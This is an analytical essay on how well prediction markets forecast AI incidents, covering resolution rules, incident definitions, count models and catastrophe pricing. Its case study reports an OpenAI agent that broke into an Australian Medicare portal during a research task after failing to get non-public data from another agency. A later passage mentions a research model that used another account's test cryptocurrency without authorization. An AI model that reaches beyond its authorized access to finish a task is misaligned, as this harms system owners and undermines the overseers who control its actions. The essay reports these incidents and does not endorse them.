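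Exchanges could set similar limits for contracts whose outcomes a few people can decide, such as whether a company will pause training or release a model by a certain day. Contracts that depend on several companies' results need them less. But limits also restrict honest traders who could correct a wrong price, and a manipulator might avoid them by using several accounts.

People who use prices as forecasts can take their own precautions. Averaging the price over a week would have almost eliminated the effect of the 2004 attack, since even a 44-point error that lasts an hour changes a weekly average by less than 0.3 points. Averaging would do little against the changes on Manifold, most of which were still there a week later. For a small AI market, comparing the price with a forecast from people who haven't seen it is more useful.

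## Can markets forecast AI incidents?

Markets are poorly suited to forecasting most AI incidents. Unlike a football match, an AI incident can happen on any day, people may disagree about whether it counts as one, and the company responsible may be the only one that knows about it. Traders have few past cases to learn from, and few people trade contracts on new ones.

### A breach that took three months to come out

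In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent's task was to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reported that it accessed both public and non-public files on the Medicare portal. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

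Emails and text messages that the government later released show how slowly the news spread.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI records the breach after reviewing past agent runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a government inbox for security tips |
| September 11 | Government staff notice the email |
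| September 15 | Staff confirm the vulnerability |
| September 24 | News outlets report the breach |

Suppose an exchange had offered a contract on whether an AI agent would break into a government system by June 30, and had closed it in July. The contract would have resolved as No, because there was no public evidence of the breach. People who bet on Yes would have lost despite being right. Anyone who later used the contract to test the market's calibration would also have recorded the wrong outcome.

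A similar dispute has already led to a lawsuit. The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) describes a contract on whether the company Strategy would sell bitcoin by the end of May. Polymarket resolved the contract as No, although Strategy disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31.

Exchanges could reduce this problem by setting one deadline for the incident and a later one for the evidence. If the invented contract had allowed evidence until December 31, it would have resolved correctly. But the exchange would have held traders' money for several more months, and OpenAI employees who knew about the breach in August could have bought Yes contracts for six weeks before the public found out.

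### What counts as one incident?

The AI Incident Database, a public catalog, includes alleged harms and near misses that involve an AI system, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) notes that the definitions in the European Union's AI Act and from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) require harm to people, rights, property or the environment. The Medicare breach clearly fits the database's definition, but it might not meet the stricter ones, since no one has shown that it hurt anybody.

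The database has a single entry for the Medicare breach, but Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reported that three other government systems might have been compromised. A contract on the number of breaches in 2026 would need a rule for deciding whether such a case counts as one or four.

Some harms have no clear beginning or end. In the Netherlands, officials wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues, who help run the AI Incident Database, say it is unclear when the algorithm's role began, or whether each family's case should count as a separate incident. Chatbots create a similar problem, because the same mistake can affect thousands of users. The database's editors have proposed treating such repeats as "variants" of one incident.

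Counting news reports instead of incidents would mostly measure media attention. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database had over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, or about four reports per incident. One version of the database's *Government of Australia* page shows five reports on a single Medicare breach, and another shows six.

The number of documented incidents also depends on media attention, because the editors rely mainly on public sources. According to one Manifold question, documented incidents rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024, an increase of 56 percent. AI may have caused more harm in 2024, but journalists may also have looked harder for it.

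Companies that disclose their own incidents can look worse than those that don't. In October 2026, AI Forecast Ledger reported OpenAI's disclosure that a research model had used another account's test cryptocurrency without authorization. Without the disclosure, the public would probably never have known.

### The contracts people have traded

The busiest incident contract with a published trading record asked whether an AI agent from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, would sue a human by February 28, 2026. Struct's *Moltbook AI agent sues a human by Feb 28* lists 1,372 traders and $663,000 in volume on Polymarket. Yellow's *Can An AI Agent Actually Sue You?* quoted a price of nearly 45 cents, and MEXC's *Polymarket Gives 70% Odds That an AI Agent Will Sue a Human* quoted 70 cents. Yes cost 99.9 cents in the final trades, so traders evidently considered the matter settled.

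This contract was a weak measure of what AI agents would do on their own, because a human could file the lawsuit on an agent's behalf, and it would count even if the court dismissed it. Anyone willing to file could therefore decide the outcome. Someone who bought 10,000 contracts at 45 cents and then arranged a lawsuit would have gained $5,500, minus the cost of filing.

Polymarket's contracts on ChatGPT outages are more like sports bets, because outages are fairly common and quickly become public. The main rule, according to Accrue's *ChatGPT Outage by...?*, is that OpenAI must classify the problem as a "Partial/Full Outage" by the time it marks it as resolved. Struct's *ChatGPT outage by May 8* lists OpenAI's status page as the main source, so OpenAI chooses the label that decides a bet on its own service.

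Questions about more serious harm appear mainly on Manifold, the play-money exchange, and few people trade them. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* resolves yes if an AI system escapes human control and causes over $100 million in damage in 2026. In May, it had 26 traders and a price of 25 percent. Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* had seven traders and a price of 21 percent.

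Prices on such questions partly reflect who will judge the result. The result of the Manifold market *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur* depended on the opinion of Rob Toews, a Forbes writer who had predicted such an incident for 2025. The price was 40 percent in October 2025. One trader said they would have bet it down to 20 percent under stricter rules that did not rely on Toews's judgment.

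That trader then wrote a stricter set of questions on Manifold, *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* An incident counted as the work of a misaligned agent only if it showed unambiguously that the AI had acted maliciously and intentionally. Another user replied that real cases are never so clear, and that the result would reveal more about the judge than about AI. The Medicare breach would probably fail this test, because the agent seems to have been trying to finish the research it was given.

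Canceling disputed questions is fair to traders, but it removes the hardest cases from the record, so the remaining results make incidents look easier to define than they are. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts each death as $10 million of damage. Its creator told other users that a year with only borderline incidents would resolve as N/A, which cancels the bets.

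### Forecasting from past incidents

A simple count model needs no traders. Suppose there were four incidents in the past 24 months, or one every six months on average. If incidents occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in a period is

1 − e^(−m)

where m is the average number expected in that period. For the next six months, m is 1, so the chance is 63 percent. Other assumptions give very different answers.

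| Assumption | Expected incidents in six months | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| The past rate continues | 1 | 63% |
| The rate doubles | 2 | 86% |
| Half of past incidents went unreported | 2 | 86% |
| The four entries describe only two separate incidents | 0.5 | 39% |

If half of all incidents never become public, the chance of an incident is 86 percent, but the chance of one that becomes public is still 63 percent. A contract that requires public evidence should therefore cost about 63 cents, while a government deciding how much to spend on security should use the 86 percent figure. Delays lower the contract's value further. If incidents take three months to become public, only those in the first three months can be known by the deadline, and the chance of a Yes falls to 39 percent.

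The growth in reported incidents can also be misleading. If the true rate rose by 56 percent a year, as the documented total did from 2023 to 2024, the model would predict 1.7 incidents in the next six months and an 82 percent chance of at least one. But if better reporting explained the whole increase, the true rate would not have changed.

Even with perfect records, four incidents are too few to measure the rate precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 10 incidents per 24 months, which puts the chance of an incident in the next six months between 24 and 92 percent. Market prices of 50 and 75 percent would therefore both be consistent with the same history.

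### Catastrophes

Most catastrophe contracts should trade at a few cents, the range where the evidence on longshots showed prices are least reliable. Unlike the result of a game, a catastrophe can also change what the winnings are worth.

Let p be the chance of a catastrophe and v the value of a dollar afterward, compared with a dollar if the catastrophe doesn't happen. The price at which a trader is indifferent between Yes and No is

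pv/(pv + 1 − p)

If a catastrophe has a 5 percent chance of happening and money would keep its value afterward, a contract that pays a dollar if it happens costs 5 cents. If a dollar would be worth only a fifth as much afterward, perhaps because the exchange might not survive to pay, the price is about 1 cent. If money would be worthless, the price is zero however likely the catastrophe is, because people who bet against it lose nothing of value if they are wrong.

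A smaller disaster could have the opposite effect. If a dollar would be worth twice as much to people afterward, they would pay up to 9.5 cents for the same 5 percent chance, as insurance. The long wait for a result also tends to keep low prices too high. No one has enough results to know which of these errors is largest.

A winning Yes bet on human extinction can never pay out. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks extinction is highly likely, tried to avoid this problem. His Manifold question asks whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030, but it resolves as N/A in 2027. Traders can profit only by buying and then selling at a higher price before that date, so they are betting on what other traders will think. His question was priced at 13 percent, and a similar one by another user at 5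 percent.

Even market prices for less extreme disasters were inconsistent. Manifold traders gave a 56 percent chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 10,000 people before 2029, and a 55 percent chance that one would kill at least 1,000. The first can't be more likely than the second. Each question had fewer than 15 traders, which may have been too few to correct the mistake.

Metaculus avoids the payout problem because its forecasters don't bet. Their median forecasts were a 33 percent chance that some catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity this century, and a 40 percent chance that AI would be the cause if this happened. Multiplying the two gives a 13 percent chance of an AI catastrophe. But forecasters disagreed so much that the same calculation gives 2 percent with the lower quartiles and 39 percent with the upper quartiles.

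An exchange may also choose not to host such a contract. Within hours, Polymarket removed one on a nuclear detonation, after close to $1 million in trading, according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026*.

### Who would trade without a subsidy?

Obscure incidents attract few of the casual bettors whose losses pay for other people's research. The magazine Asterisk (2026) found that prediction markets help people follow risks that are already in the news but rarely reveal new ones, because a story must be large before it attracts many traders. Few people would have traded a contract on Australia's Medicare portal in May 2026. (The article's author runs a company that provides AI forecasts, which compete with markets.)

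Questions that are important but not much fun to bet on can attract little betting, as Kalshi's early COVID-19 contracts did. Its weekly contracts on case numbers and vaccinations averaged only $8,000 in volume. One implied a 3 percent chance that German cases would pass 35,000 in a week in December 2021, and it resolved as Yes. Asterisk found no sign that hospitals or public health agencies used the forecasts.

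Traders have not shown much more interest in computer security. Struct's *Hack Markets* lists $3.08 million in total volume for Polymarket contracts with that tag, about a seventh of what traders spent on the June 2026 contract for the best AI model.

Companies that use AI agents might buy Yes contracts to protect themselves against losses, but ordinary insurance would usually suit them better. A contract on a breach at any company would pay out even if the buyer suffered no damage, and might pay nothing if the buyer's own breach didn't meet the contract's definition.

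A sponsor could instead pay for an automated market maker, which always offers a price. Under a common rule devised by the economist Robin Hanson, the most it can lose on a contract that starts at 50 cents is

b × ln 2

where b determines how slowly the price moves. If buying 100 contracts raises the price from 50 to 60 cents, b is about 247 and the maximum loss is $171. If the same change takes 10,000 contracts, the maximum is about $17,000. That is a small cost for an insurer or government, but the money will attract useful information only if someone outside the AI company can find it.

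### When a warning prevents the event

A useful forecast of an incident can look wrong because it led people to prevent the incident. If a market gives a 30 percent chance of a breach and the government responds by fixing the weakness, the breach may never happen. The forecast will then get a worse Brier score than a 5 percent forecast that prompted nobody to act.

Traders may try to allow for the government's response, but sometimes no price can be accurate. Suppose the chance of a breach is 30 percent if the government does nothing and 10 percent if it acts, and it acts only when the price is above 20 percent. A price of 30 percent would lead the government to act, reducing the chance to 10 percent, but at a price of 10 percent it wouldn't act, and the chance would be 30 percent. The price might settle near 20 percent if traders think the government is equally likely to act or not, but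 officials couldn't learn from that price how likely a breach is with or without action, which is what they need to know.

A scored panel can give those two probabilities separately. It can also discuss confidential reports and wait a year for evidence without tying up anyone's money. Its members could build a track record on short-term questions, such as how many incidents a database will add next quarter.

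Count models are better for frequent events with consistent records, such as chatbot outages. For rarer incidents, such as breaches by AI agents, a panel could start from the count and adjust it for underreporting, new models and recent security fixes. Markets are most useful when an incident is already widely discussed and the remaining question has a clear answer and a near deadline, such as whether a company will restore a service by Friday.
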